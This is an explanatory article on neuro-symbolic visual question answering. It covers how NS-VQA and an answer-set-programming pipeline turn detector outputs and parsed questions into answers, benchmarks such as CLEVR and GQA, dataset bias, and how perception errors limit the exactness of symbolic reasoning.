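# Neuro-symbolic visual question answering: neural perception, symbolic solvers and reliability

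## What does it mean to separate seeing from reasoning?

Visual question answering (VQA) means answering a natural-language question about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) poses the task in an open-ended form, allowing any question about any picture, with answers usually one to three words long. Its dataset has about 205,000 photographs and 50,000 clip-art scenes, with some 760,000 questions. Typical questions are "How many bikes are there?" and "Does this person have 20/20 vision?" People wrote the questions, and ten other people answered each one. A system's answer counts as fully correct if at least three of the ten gave it.

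Some visual questions take several steps to answer. *A Neuro-Symbolic ASP Pipeline for Visual Question Answering* (Eiter, Higuera and colleagues, 2022) works through an example about a computer-rendered picture of simple solids: "How many large things are either cyan metallic cylinders or yellow blocks?" A person would find the cyan metal cylinders and the yellow blocks, combine the two groups, discard the small objects and count the rest. The answer for that picture is 0.

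A neuro-symbolic system separates seeing from reasoning. Neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples, turn the picture into a list of objects and the question into a formal query. The system then applies explicit rules to the list and the query to compute the answer. The main alternative is the end-to-end model, a single trained network that maps the image and question to an answer with no separate symbolic stage.

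### The parts of a split system

An object detector is a neural network that puts a box around each object in an image and scores what the object might be. The detector that Eiter and colleagues use outputs a table with one row per box. Each row holds the coordinates of two corners, a confidence score for the box, and 96 class scores between 0 and 1, one for each combination of the two sizes, eight colours, two materials and three shapes that objects in these pictures can have. A row might give 0.91 to "small cyan metal cylinder", 0.06 to "small blue metal cylinder" and almost nothing to the other 94.

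Keeping the best-scoring class in each row yields a scene representation, a symbolic list of objects with their attributes and positions. If the list also stores relations such as "left of", it is a scene graph. Here is an invented scene with four objects, leaving out the positions:

| Object | Size | Colour | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | small | cyan | metal | cylinder |
| B | large | cyan | rubber | cylinder |
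| C | large | yellow | metal | sphere |
| D | small | yellow | rubber | cube |

The question must also be translated into a functional program, which is a chain of basic operations. The program for the question about cylinders and blocks has nine operations. Its first branch starts from the whole scene and keeps the metal objects (A and C), then the cyan ones (A), then the cylinders (still A). The second branch also starts from the whole scene and keeps the yellow objects (C and D), then the cubes (D). A union combines the results, A and D, a filter for large objects removes both, and a count returns 0.

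The simplest way to run such a program is with a program executor, fixed code that carries out the operations in order. A symbolic solver is more general and derives whatever follows from a set of facts and rules. One rule, for example, puts an object in the output of the yellow filter if the object is in the input and is yellow. Rules can also act as constraints. The question "What colour is the cube?" presupposes exactly one cube, so a constraint can make the solver reject any reading of the scene that has two. Eiter and colleagues write their rules in answer-set programming, a logic-programming language whose solver returns the sets of facts consistent with a program's rules.

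### Three designs

A typical end-to-end model of 2016 used one network to turn the image into a vector of numbers, another to do the same for the question, and a few final layers to pick an answer from a list of common ones. Today's vision-language models (VLMs), pretrained models that take images and text and produce text, are far bigger and more capable, but they also compute the answer without first producing a list of objects that a person could check.

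Neural module networks are an intermediate case. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that parses each question and assembles a network to match. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one module produces a heatmap of the red regions and another produces a heatmap of the circles. A third shifts the circle heatmap upward, a fourth intersects it with the red one, and a fifth judges whether anything remains. The computation is structured like a program, but every operation is a small trained network. Andreas and colleagues call the approach "crucially not logical" because the values stay continuous until the final answer. They also combine the result with the prediction of a network that reads only the question, partly so that the system can guess "brown" for the colour of a bear when the image is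 poor.

In the full split, only named symbols pass from vision to reasoning, and the operations on them are fixed code. Yi, Wu and colleagues built the best-known system of this kind in *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (2018). The idea is older, since Andreas and colleagues had already contrasted their modules with "classical" systems that parsed the question and then relied on fixed logical inference. A module network can learn from images, questions and answers alone, whereas a split system normally needs labelled objects to train its detector.

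The term "neuro-symbolic" has more than one meaning. *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning* (Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues, 2020) applies it to module networks as well, though it describes them as still entangled with vision. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, requires symbolic structures that have well-defined semantics and take a direct part in learning or inference. A module network meets this requirement only partly, at best, because its layout is symbolic but its operations are learned. The narrower sense is more useful here because the claims about exactness and inspection depend on it.

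### Dataset bias, CLEVR and GQA

Early VQA models scored well partly because of dataset bias, regularities in the questions and answers that make guesses more likely to be right. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, report that in the 2015 dataset "tennis" is correct for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" scores 87%. One reason is that the question writers were looking at the picture, and people seldom ask about a clock tower unless there is one. A model given only the question scored 48%, compared with 60% for the best model also given the image.

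Goyal and colleagues then collected, for most questions, a second image that resembles the first but has a different answer. The best model's accuracy fell from 60% to 54% on the balanced set. Retraining on the full balanced set, about twice the size of the old one, brought accuracy back to 59%, so better data recovered most of the loss without a symbolic stage.

In *CLEVR*, Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) compare such models to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching it. They also complain that when a model failed on an existing benchmark, nobody could tell whether it had misrecognised an object or reasoned badly about it. They built the CLEVR dataset to fix both problems. It has 100,000 rendered images, each with three to ten simple solids, and about a million questions from 90 templates. Software samples a scene graph,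 renders the picture from it, fills in a question template and runs the question's functional program on the scene graph to get the answer. It also discards some questions to even out the answers within each template.

Every model scored about 50%, which is chance, on questions that compare two objects, such as whether a cube and a sphere are the same size. Some bias remained, since a network without access to the image still answered 42% of the counting questions correctly, but models had much less bias to exploit than before.

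CLEVR suits split systems unusually well. Johnson and colleagues generated every question from a scene graph, a functional program and an executor, which are the same pieces that a split system has to recover. They warned that a hand-crafted system with explicit knowledge of the CLEVR world might score well and still fail in real-world settings, so they asked for other datasets to be used alongside it.

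One of those is GQA, by Hudson and Manning (2019), who object that CLEVR has so few kinds of object that a model can memorise all the combinations. GQA keeps the generated questions and functional programs but uses 113,000 real photographs with scene graphs that people annotated. Its vocabulary covers 2,690 classes of objects, attributes and relations. "What color is the apple on the white table?" becomes a program that selects the table, filters for white, follows the relation "on" to the apple and queries its colour. From 22 million generated questions, Hudson and Manning drew a balanced set of 1.7 million. On that set, a model without the image scored 42.1%, strong models of the time scored 54.1% and people scored 89.3%.

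Much larger models still answer from expectation instead of from the image. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading VLMs on altered pictures of familiar things, such as five-legged dogs and an Adidas-style logo with a fourth stripe. The models' accuracy fell from 100% on the unaltered pictures to an average of 17% on the altered ones. In a similar test of 16 newer models, mostly open-weight, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal images to 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In about 77% of their errors on the altered images, the models gave the usual count for that kind of object, so poor counting ability is an unlikely explanation. The models had step-by-step reasoning switched off for the main test, but switching it on for four of them added only about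 four points.

### The argument for the split

Laid out as premises, the general case looks like this:

1. Neural networks are good at recognising objects and their attributes.
2. Rules are exact. Counting a list of seven objects gives seven every time, however long the program around the count.
3. The interface is narrow. An engineer can test the detector against labelled scenes, test the executor against known programs, and replace either one without retraining the other.
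4. The symbols that cross the interface are correct, and they are sufficient for the question.

If all four hold, the system answers correctly, and when it fails, someone can find out where. Yi and colleagues make a similar argument and add that a split system needs less training data.

Applying a rule exactly helps only if the rule matches what the questioner meant. In CLEVR it does by construction. Johnson and colleagues found ordinary spatial words hard to define precisely, so they defined "behind" by projecting the camera's direction onto the ground plane, and the questions follow that definition. Someone who asks what is behind a sofa may mean something different.

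Recent evidence also casts doubt on the premise about recognition. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 VLMs on questions that are easy for people, and 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, although only 58% of the prompts included an image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks as 53% perceptual, 41% involving inference about something not directly visible, and 5% errors of abstract reasoning. Neither test is a representative sample of everyday questions (*Humanity's First Exam* kept only prompts that at least one model had failed), and a general VLM differs from a detector trained on 96 classes. Still, if most errors arise before reasoning starts, an exact reasoner can fix only a minority of them.

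The last premise, that the symbols are correct and sufficient, is the most open to doubt. If the detector mislabels B as metal in the four-object scene above, the executor runs correctly but returns the wrong answer, 1. If the detector instead mislabels D as brown, the answer is still 0, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the list of symbols is correct.

Whether the perception output contains enough information to answer the question is a separate issue. Amizadeh and colleagues give the example "What is behind the broken wooden chair?" If the detector has no label for "broken", or scores it too low, a strict filter finds no such chair, and the program can't look for what is behind it. Many end-to-end models answer anyway, because the picture has only one chair and the strong signal for "chair" outweighs the weak ones. An ordinary list of objects also wouldn't settle whether someone in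 a picture has 20/20 vision.

The same team found that their logic-based system answers 96% of GQA questions when it receives human-annotated scene graphs instead of a detector's output. This is good evidence for exact rules, and it means that nearly all the remaining difficulty is in producing the scene graph from the image. But GQA's questions were generated from those same scene graphs, so the graphs already contained the information needed to answer them. They may not contain what is needed to answer a question that a person makes up.

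### What "reliable" can mean

Advocates of the split often call it more reliable, and the word covers at least four properties that can come apart.

The simplest measure of reliability is accuracy, the share of questions a system answers correctly on test data that resemble its training data. But an average can hide inconsistency. The five best models in the test by Kelly and colleagues got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer four variants of a question correctly four times each. A deterministic executor always gives the same answer for a given scene representation and program, even if that answer is wrong.

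Accuracy under distribution shift is how well a system does when the test data differ from the training data. Johnson and colleagues trained models on scenes where cubes came in four colours and cylinders in the other four, then tested them on scenes with the palettes swapped. On questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders, the best model's accuracy dropped from 85% to 51%. This is covariate shift, where the inputs change but the rules stay the same. The swap would not change an executor's rules, but it could hurt a detector badly. A detector with a separate score for each combination of shape and colour would have had no training examples of a yellow cylinder.

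Abstention means returning no answer instead of a doubtful one. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) measure it by coverage (the share of questions a system answers) and risk (its error rate on those questions). Models with over 70% accuracy could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions when risk was limited to 1% and only the model's own confidence score was used to decide when to abstain. The paper's Effective Reliability score combines coverage and risk by averaging points over all questions, with up to 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −c for a wrong answer, where c is the penalty for an error. With c = 10, a system that gets 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong scores −2.3. If it abstained on 20 of those 30, it would score −0.3.

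Current VLMs rarely abstain unprompted. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) gave open and closed models questions that could not be answered from the photograph, and the models declined only 11.4% and 16.3% of them, respectively. When asked directly whether each question was answerable, the same models identified 78.0% and 94.9% of the unanswerable ones, but the closed models also rejected nearly a third of the answerable questions. On spatial questions, *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) reports that no model got above 55% on both precision (the share of its abstentions that were warranted) and recall (the share of warranted abstentions that it made).

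The remaining property is that someone can locate an error. When the detector calls B metal and the system answers 1, the intermediate results show B passing the metal filter, and a person who can see the picture can trace the error to one entry in one row. An end-to-end model that answers 1 has no such row to check. People are less likely to find mistakes that leave the answer unchanged, like the brown label on D, because nobody looks for them. Johnson and colleagues found that on many CLEVR questions, a system can get a step wrong or skip it and still answer correctly.

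## How does a split system turn a picture and a question into an answer?

NS-VQA, which Yi and colleagues published in 2018, consists of three trained networks and one piece of ordinary code. Two of the networks turn the picture into a table of objects, and the third turns the question into a program. The code then runs the program on the table to get the answer.

### From pixels to a table

The picture first goes to Mask R-CNN, an object detector that also marks which pixels belong to each object. NS-VQA's version has 48 classes, one for each combination of three shapes, two materials and eight colours, such as "blue rubber cube". The system drops every candidate object with a box score below 0.9.

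This cut-off permanently discards information. Suppose a large cylinder hides most of a small sphere, and the detector gives the sphere's box a score of 0.85, which is below the cut-off. The sphere is left out of the table, and the later steps have no record that it was probably there. A count that should include it comes out one short, with no sign that the answer is uncertain. Labelling also discards information, since the table holds one colour per object and no second choice.

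A separate ResNet-34 network estimates each object's position in three dimensions. It takes both the object's segment and the whole picture as input, because the segment alone doesn't show where the object is. The result is a table with one row per object, giving its size, colour, material, shape and coordinates. The size label presumably also comes from the ResNet-34, since the 48 classes leave out size, although the paper's main text lists it among the detector's outputs.

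### From a question to a program

The question parser is a sequence-to-sequence network, a design that researchers had developed for machine translation. Here it translates English into a list of operations. An encoder reads the question in both directions and produces a vector e_i for each word i. A decoder then outputs the program one operation at a time. At step t it computes a vector q_t from the previous operation and compares it with the vector of every word:

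α_ti ∝ exp(q_t · e_i)  and  c_t = Σ_i α_ti e_i

The weights α_ti sum to 1 over the words, so c_t is an average of the word vectors, weighted toward the words most relevant to the current step. A final layer takes q_t and c_t and gives a probability for each possible next operation. This design doesn't guarantee a sensible program. The parser can leave out a step or put two steps in an order that makes no sense, and the executor must handle these errors.

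### Running the program

The executor is a set of 40 small Python functions, which Yi and colleagues call modules. Each module accepts one type of input and returns one type of output:

| Modules | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| scene | the whole table | list of all objects |
| filter (15 versions, one per attribute value) | list | the objects that match |
| unique | list | the only object in it |
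| relate (left, right, front, behind) | one object | list of objects on that side |
| same (size, colour, material, shape) | one object | list of other objects that share the attribute |
| union, intersect | two lists | one list |
| count | list | number |
| exist | list | yes or no |
| query (size, colour, material, shape) | one object | attribute value |
| equal, greater than, less than | two values or two numbers | yes or no |

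Here is an invented scene with five objects. For readability, the table gives only the left–right coordinate, which increases to the right.

| Object | Size | Colour | Material | Shape | Left–right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | green | rubber | cube | −2.1 |
| 2 | small | red | metal | cylinder | 0.6 |
| 3 | small | purple | metal | cube | 1.9 |
| 4 | large | grey | rubber | cylinder | −0.7 |
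| 5 | small | blue | metal | sphere | −1.4 |

The question is "What colour is the cube to the left of the metal cylinder?" The correct program has eight steps:

| Step | Module | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | scene | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | filter material: metal | 2, 3, 5 |
| 3 | filter shape: cylinder | 2 |
| 4 | unique | object 2 |
| 5 | relate: left | 1, 4, 5 |
| 6 | filter shape: cube | 1 |
| 7 | unique | object 1 |
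| 8 | query colour | green |

Step 5 compares left–right coordinates. Objects 1, 4 and 5 have smaller values than object 2's 0.6, so they are to its left. Steps 3 and 4 both give object 2, but as different types. Step 3 returns a list that happens to have one member, and step 4 returns the object itself, which "relate" needs as its input.

Some questions need a program with two branches. One example in the paper is "Is the purple thing the same shape as the large gray rubber thing?" The program first finds the grey object and queries its shape, which is "cube". A new "scene" step then starts again from the full list of objects, and the program finds the purple object, whose shape is "sphere". The last module compares the two shapes and returns "no".

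If the parser had left out step 4 in the example above, "relate" would have received a list instead of an object. When NS-VQA encounters such a type mismatch, it raises an error flag and picks a random answer from those the program's last module could return. The guess is right one time in eight for a colour question, which has eight possible answers, and half the time for a yes-or-no question. Guessing makes sense on a benchmark that counts a missing answer as wrong, but it is a poor choice in practical use because it hides one of the few failures the system can detect by itself.

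Johnson and colleagues define "unique" more strictly in CLEVR, where it raises an error unless the list has exactly one member. Yi and colleagues describe each module in a single line, and one of their conference reviewers objected that the paper never formally defines its program language.

### How the networks learn

*Neural-Symbolic Visual Question Answering (NS-VQA)* trains its vision component on 4,000 annotated images. CLEVR has no pixel masks, so Yi and colleagues used its generator to render new images with masks, attribute labels and 3D coordinates for every object. Yi notes in the published code that no images from the original training set were used in training.

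The question parser learns in two stages. It first trains on a few hundred questions paired with their correct programs. Yi and colleagues used 90, 180 or 270 pairs, taking one, two or three questions from each of CLEVR's 90 templates. The parser then trains on questions paired only with their answers.

The practice stage needs a special method, because a program is a chain of discrete choices. Ordinary training nudges a network's numbers in whatever direction reduces the error, but there is nothing halfway between "filter red" and "filter blue" to nudge towards. REINFORCE, an older reinforcement-learning method, gets around this by trial and error. The parser samples a program, the executor runs it, and the reward r depends only on whether the answer is correct. The update to the parser's parameters θ is proportional to

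(r − b) ∇_θ log p_θ(program | question)

where b is a baseline that makes the updates less noisy. When a program earns more than the baseline, all of its steps become more probable for that question. When it earns less, they become less probable. The initial examples matter because a parser that started from nothing would produce almost no program that ran, and most of its rewards would come from lucky guesses.

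Fixed modules make the parser easier to train. In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) built IEP, a neural module network with a learned parser. They found it hard to train the parser and the modules together, because the parser had to choose modules whose functions were still changing, while the modules had to learn from programs that might not match the question. In NS-VQA, "filter red" means the same thing throughout training, so a correct program earns a reward whenever the scene table is correct.

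The reward doesn't measure how the parser reached the answer. In an example from the paper's supplement, a question asks for the colour of the thing in front of the brown thing, and the trained parser added a step that intersects the result with the full list of objects. That step changes nothing, so the answer was right and the program earned full reward. Wrong programs can also earn full reward, since they have an even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. NS-VQA still recovered the correct program much more often than IEP did.

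### The CLEVR results and what each system needed

In 2018, IEP's main rivals for the top score on CLEVR were two new systems. *Transparency by Design* (2018) describes TbD-net, a network of trained modules that pass highlighted image regions from one step to the next. *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) presents the MAC network, an end-to-end model built as a chain of 12 identical cells. Each cell picks out some words of the question, looks up the matching parts of the image and updates a memory vector. A final layer then chooses one of 28 answers.

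| System | Programs used in training | Annotated scenes | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NS-VQA | 90 | 4,000 | 74.4% |
| NS-VQA | 180 | 4,000 | 89.5% |
| NS-VQA | 270 | 4,000 | 99.8% |
| IEP | 9,000 | none | 88.6% |
| IEP | 18,000 | none | 95.4% |
| IEP | 700,000 | none | 96.9% |
| TbD-net | 700,000 | none | 99.1% |
| MAC | none | none | 98.9% |
| People | – | – | 92.6% |

At its best, NS-VQA got about one question in 500 wrong, compared with about one in 90 for MAC. Both did much better than the people who took the test, so by the end of 2018 CLEVR scores left little room to distinguish one design from another. Both systems were also tested on pictures made in the same way as the training pictures. NS-VQA did much worse when cubes and cylinders had unfamiliar colours, and on questions written by people.

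The picture side was the same in all three NS-VQA rows, so wrong programs account for the whole 25-point gap between 74.4% and 99.8%. On questions that compare two numbers, where random guessing gets 50%, the system got 53.7% with 90 examples and 99.9% with 270. Repeated runs with different sets of 270 examples varied by less than 0.1 points, so the result barely depended on which examples were chosen.

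NS-VQA needed more annotation than a comparison of 270 programs with 700,000 suggests. At three to ten objects per scene, the 4,000 images contain between 12,000 and 40,000 objects, each with a mask, four labels and a position. A generator produces these annotations automatically, but people would have to annotate photographs by hand. Another reviewer of Yi and colleagues' paper pointed out that the method needs stronger supervision about scene structure than its rivals, but thought such labels should be easier to get than programs. MAC learned without scene labels or programs, from about 700,000 questions with answers and image features from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs.

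The split system does need fewer training questions. With a tenth of the training questions, about 70,000, MAC reached 85.5%, and the other systems that Hudson and Manning tested got between 49.0% and 54.9%. NS-VQA reached 99.8% with only 9,000 questions, provided that each came with its program. Part of the reason is surely that MAC had to learn what "cylinder" looks like from answers alone, while NS-VQA learned it from annotated scenes. The two designs therefore need different kinds of data, and which kind is easier to obtain depends on whether labelled objects are already available.

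The split also saves storage. NS-VQA's table takes up less than 100 bytes per image, while a system like IEP has to keep either the picture or its feature maps, which take up at least 20,000 bytes. NS-VQA can answer new questions from the table alone after the picture is deleted, but adding a column to the table would require the picture.

MAC's remaining errors were mostly off-by-one counts and mistakes about objects largely hidden behind others. An exact "count" module removes miscounts of objects that the detector found, but it doesn't help with hidden objects. When Yi and colleagues retrained NS-VQA on scenes from the video game Minecraft, it reached 87.3% accuracy with 500 programs, and most of the wrong answers came from heavily hidden objects.

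### What an exact executor guarantees

Let S* be the true scene table, P* a program that expresses what the question asks, and E the executor. If E is exact, the correct answer is E(P*, S*). The system works with its own table S and program P, and returns E(P, S). If S = S* and P = P*, the two calculations are the same, so the answer is correct. When E is exact, a wrong answer must therefore come from an error in the scene table, the program or both, not from the reasoning step.

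The guarantee holds as long as the coordinates in S put the objects in the right order, even though they never exactly match the true ones. This is because "left" and "behind" depend only on the objects' order along a direction. CLEVR's generator makes that order easier to get right by leaving a small margin between the centres of any two objects.

Two recent experiments confirm that the guarantee holds in running code. In *WINE*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) adapted NS-VQA's published executor to read spatial relations from a supplied list. Given correct programs and attributes, the executor correctly answered all 1,024 CLEVR questions in their test. When a small VLM with added classifiers predicted the attributes, accuracy fell to 91.7%. The programs and relations were still correct, so every wrong answer came from a misread attribute.

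In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) started with perfect concept labels on four visual tasks, flipped each label with some probability, and passed the result to a fixed set of rules. With no flips, task accuracy was 100%. Accuracy fell as flips became more frequent, but never below the share of images in which every label was correct, because the rules always produce a correct answer from a fully correct set of labels.

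A right answer doesn't imply that the steps behind it were right. The mislabelled yellow cube in the earlier four-object scene left the answer right, and a wrong program can do the same. Kim and colleagues altered one operation in each of 204 of their 1,024 programs, for example by swapping colours or reversing a direction. The accuracy of their own system, which runs the same kind of program on sets of possible attribute values, dropped from 91.4% to 80.8%. That is a loss of about 108 answers, so nearly half of the altered programs did no net damage, and scoring only the answers would have missed those faults.

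The guarantee also assumes that the system's vocabulary can express S* and P*. In the broken-chair example it cannot, because the detector has no label for "broken". A program can also run without errors but answer a different question. Kim and colleagues describe a program that checks whether a blue cup is blue when the question was whether it is red.

### How errors add up

The guarantee holds only if the entire scene is read correctly, which is difficult when there are many objects. If the detector reads each object correctly with probability q, and the errors are independent, it reads all n objects correctly with probability q^n. For q = 0.99, that is 97% with three objects and 90% with ten. If 0.99 is instead the accuracy of each label, then the probability for ten objects with four labels each is 0.99^40, or about 67%.

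Real errors are not independent. A badly lit or crowded picture tends to produce several at once, which leaves more of the other pictures fully correct than the formula predicts. But errors still compound in practice. One of the datasets that Chen and colleagues used has dashcam-style images with 21 yes-or-no labels each, such as whether there is a red light. After training on those labels, their VLM got all 21 right for only 37% of the test images. If the errors were independent, an accuracy of about 95% per label would produce that figure.

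Both scene errors and program errors can make an answer wrong. The share of correct answers is at least 1 minus the share of wrong scenes minus the share of wrong programs, whether or not the two kinds of error are independent. If 4% of the scenes and 1% of the programs contain a mistake, at least 95% of the answers are right.

Actual accuracy is usually higher than this minimum, because most questions depend on only part of the scene. In the worked example, the table has 20 labels, but the answer doesn't depend on any of the sizes, the colours of objects 2 to 5, or whether objects 1, 3 and 5 are metal. Misreading any one of the other eight labels could change the answer. At 99% accuracy per label, all 20 are right 82% of the time, but the eight that matter are all right 92% of the time.

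Those eight labels are spread over all five objects, though the question mentions only two. The program checks every object to find the metal cylinder, so the detector must not misread object 5, a metal sphere, as a cylinder. A question is safer when fewer labels can change its answer, and the number of objects it mentions is only a rough guide to that. "Is there a metal thing?" is very safe in this scene because the detector would have to misread all three metal objects to make the answer wrong. One of Chen and colleagues' tasks, which asks whether a row of handwritten 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, is at the other extreme because any single misread digit makes the answer wrong. Two misread digits cancel out, so if each of three digits is misread with probability 0.1, the answer is right 75.6% of the time, although all three digits are right only 72.9% of the time.

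Some errors are also easier to notice than others. Of the eight labels that matter in the example, only the colour of object 1 can, if misread on its own, lead to a normal-looking wrong answer. A single mistake in any of the other seven either does no harm or leaves a "unique" step with no object or with two, which the strict CLEVR definition treats as an error. The test by Kim and colleagues shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. When NS-VQA's executor ran on predicted attributes, it missed 85 of the 1,024 questions, returning no answer to 62 and a wrong answer to 23. A stricter executor on the same attributes gave only 17 wrong answers but left 94 questions unanswered. Counting questions often lack this protection. In the question about the four-object scene, a single misread material changed the count from 0 to 1 without stopping the program.

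## What can a logic solver do when the detector is unsure?

NS-VQA keeps only one label per object, so if a red cylinder scores 0.60 for blue and 0.35 for red, the system records it as blue. The 2022 pipeline by Eiter and colleagues keeps both labels, and a logic solver uses the question to choose between them. The pipeline relies on features of answer-set programming (ASP) that a fixed program executor lacks.

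### Answer-set programming

An ASP program describes what a solution must look like, and a solver searches for solutions. The simplest statement is a fact, such as `cylinder(a)`, which means that object a is a cylinder. A rule derives new facts from existing ones:

`answer(cylinder) :- red(X), cylinder(X).`

The symbol `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and X stands for any object. If some object is both red and a cylinder, the answer is "cylinder".

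Default negation, written `not`, holds when the program has no way to derive a fact. Existence questions need it:

`exists(yes) :- red(X).`
`exists(no) :- not exists(yes).`

A "no" from these rules means only that the solver found no red object on the list, and the detector may have missed one.

Three other kinds of statement control which solutions the solver accepts:

| Statement | Example | Effect |
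|---|---|---|
| Constraint | `:- not answer(_).` | rules out any solution that contains no answer |
| Choice rule | `{red(a); blue(a)} = 1.` | makes the solver pick exactly one colour for object a |
| Weak constraint | `:~ blue(a). [511]` | adds a penalty of 511 to any solution in which a is blue |

A solution, called an answer set, satisfies every rule and contains nothing that the rules don't support. A candidate set fails if a smaller part of it also satisfies all the rules whose conditions hold in the full set. For example, if the only fact is `blue(a)` and the program has the two existence rules above, the set containing `blue(a)` and `exists(no)` is an answer set. The set containing `blue(a)` and `exists(yes)` is not, because no rule with a true condition produces `exists(yes)`, so `blue(a)` alone satisfies the rules whose conditions hold.

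A program can have one answer set, several or none. In this pipeline, each answer set corresponds to one reading of the picture. When several satisfy the constraints, the solver returns the one with the lowest total penalty.

### From detector scores to choices

Eiter and colleagues use a detector called YOLOv3, which they trained on 4,000 CLEVR images. For each box, any of the 96 classes counts as plausible if its score reaches the threshold

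θ = max(μ − α·σ, 0)

Here μ is the mean of the top class score over all boxes in a set of validation images, and σ is the standard deviation of those scores. The designer chooses α, and a larger α lets more classes through. The classes that pass go into a choice rule, which requires the solver to pick exactly one for the box.

The threshold adapts to the quality of the detector. As the detector improves with training, its top scores cluster near 1 and their standard deviation σ shrinks. With a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.25, α = 2 gives a threshold of 0.30. With a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the same α gives 0.94, and hardly any second choice scores that high.

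If no class reaches the threshold, the system keeps the k highest-scoring classes, and Eiter and colleagues set k to 1 in their experiments. With a threshold of 0.55, a box that scores 0.40 for red and 0.38 for blue therefore keeps only red, even though a second label would be especially useful when the scores are this close.

Each class that enters a choice rule also gets a weak constraint. For a class with score s, the penalty is

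min(−1000 ln s, 5000)

A score of 1 carries no penalty, a score of 0.5 carries a penalty of 693, and any score below about 0.007 carries the maximum penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the scores, so apart from the cap, the reading with the lowest total penalty is the one with the highest product of scores. If the scores were true probabilities and the detector's errors were independent, this would be the most probable reading of the scene. YOLOv3's scores for a box can add up to more than 1, so they are only a rough substitute for probabilities.

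The solver receives the question as a list of facts, one per operation, with numbers that link each operation to its inputs. A fixed set of rules defines what the operations do. Two constraints restrict the choice of labels based on the question. The first rules out any choice that gives a "unique" operation two objects. The second, shown in the table above, requires at least one answer.

### One cylinder, two readings

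Suppose a picture contains only a red cylinder. The detector is certain about its size, material and shape, but scores the blue version at 0.60 and the red version at 0.35. The mean and deviation are 0.80 and 0.25, as before. The question is "What shape is the red object?"

With α = 1 the threshold is 0.55, and only blue passes. The filter for red returns nothing, so no rule derives an answer. The requirement for an answer then rules out the only reading, so the system returns nothing.

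With α = 2 the threshold is 0.30, and both colours pass. The blue reading has a lower penalty (511) than the red one (1,050), but it gives no answer, so the constraint removes it. The red reading remains and gives the correct answer, "cylinder".

The solver does less well on two other questions about the same picture:

| Question | Blue reading (penalty 511) | Red reading (penalty 1,050) | System's answer |
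|---|---|---|---|
| What shape is the red object? | none, so ruled out | cylinder | cylinder |
| What colour is the cylinder? | blue | red | blue |
| Is there a red object? | no | yes | no |

The last two answers are wrong. Choice rules repair a label only when some constraint conflicts with the detector's first choice. The first question creates such a conflict because the phrase "the red object" implies that there is one. The other two questions have an answer under either reading, so the solver keeps the detector's wrong label. The three answers also contradict each other, since the system finds that there is no red object and that the red object is a cylinder. This can happen because the system solves each question separately and doesn't have to use the same reading of the picture for all three.

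### Questions with a false premise

Now suppose that the cylinder really is blue and the detector's scores are the same. Someone who misremembers the picture asks "What shape is the red object?" The solver gets the same input as before, so with α = 2 it again returns "cylinder". That answer was right for the first picture, but here the right response is that the picture contains no red object. With α = 1 the system would have returned nothing, which is much closer to the right response.

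CLEVR can't expose this problem, because its questions always have exactly one answer. If a CLEVR question mentions "the red object", there is one, so requiring an answer gives reliable evidence about the scene. With questions from real people, the strength of this evidence depends on how often they are mistaken. Let f be how often people ask about a red object when there is none, relative to how often they ask when there is one. If we treat the scores as probabilities, the odds of red against blue after the question are 0.35 to 0.60f, so red is more likely as long as f is below 0.58. If people ask a tenth as often when there is no red object, the odds favour red by almost six to one. But f could be much higher among people who can't see the picture, such as blind users of a phone app.

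To allow for this in ASP, a designer could simply replace the hard constraint requiring an answer with a weak constraint that adds a penalty w when there is none. The blue reading would then have a total penalty of 511 + w, against 1,050 for the red one, so the system would answer only if w were above 539. Setting w to −1000 ln f reproduces the comparison of odds above. Eiter and colleagues kept the requirement hard, which suits CLEVR, and didn't test questions with false premises.

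Vision-language models have a similar weakness. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 258 photographs, each paired with an absent object that resembled something present, such as a magazine when the photograph showed a newspaper. When asked directly whether the lookalike was in the picture, the models were right 77.78% of the time on average. When a question assumed it was there, such as by asking whether it was on the left or right, they avoided accepting the false premise only 43.51% of the time, compared with 72.76% when the absent object was an ordinary one rather than a lookalike. Step-by-step reasoning made the lookalike problem worse, lowering the average from 60.93% to 40.16% for the five models tested with and without it. None of the ten models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the strongest current models may do better.

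The causes may be similar too. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) argues that if every training question is about an object that exists, a model learns to accept whatever a question presupposes. A model trained on image descriptions rejected the false premise in the three examples the paper shows. This evidence is suggestive but thin. In the ASP pipeline, the same assumption is a single line of the program that a designer can find and change.

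### NeurASP and ProbLog

Eiter and colleagues took the idea of choice rules over detector outputs from two earlier systems. *NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) puts every class that a network can output into a choice rule, however low its score. DeepProbLog does something similar with ProbLog, a probabilistic version of the logic-programming language Prolog. Both can also use the solver's results to train the network, which the 2022 pipeline does not do.

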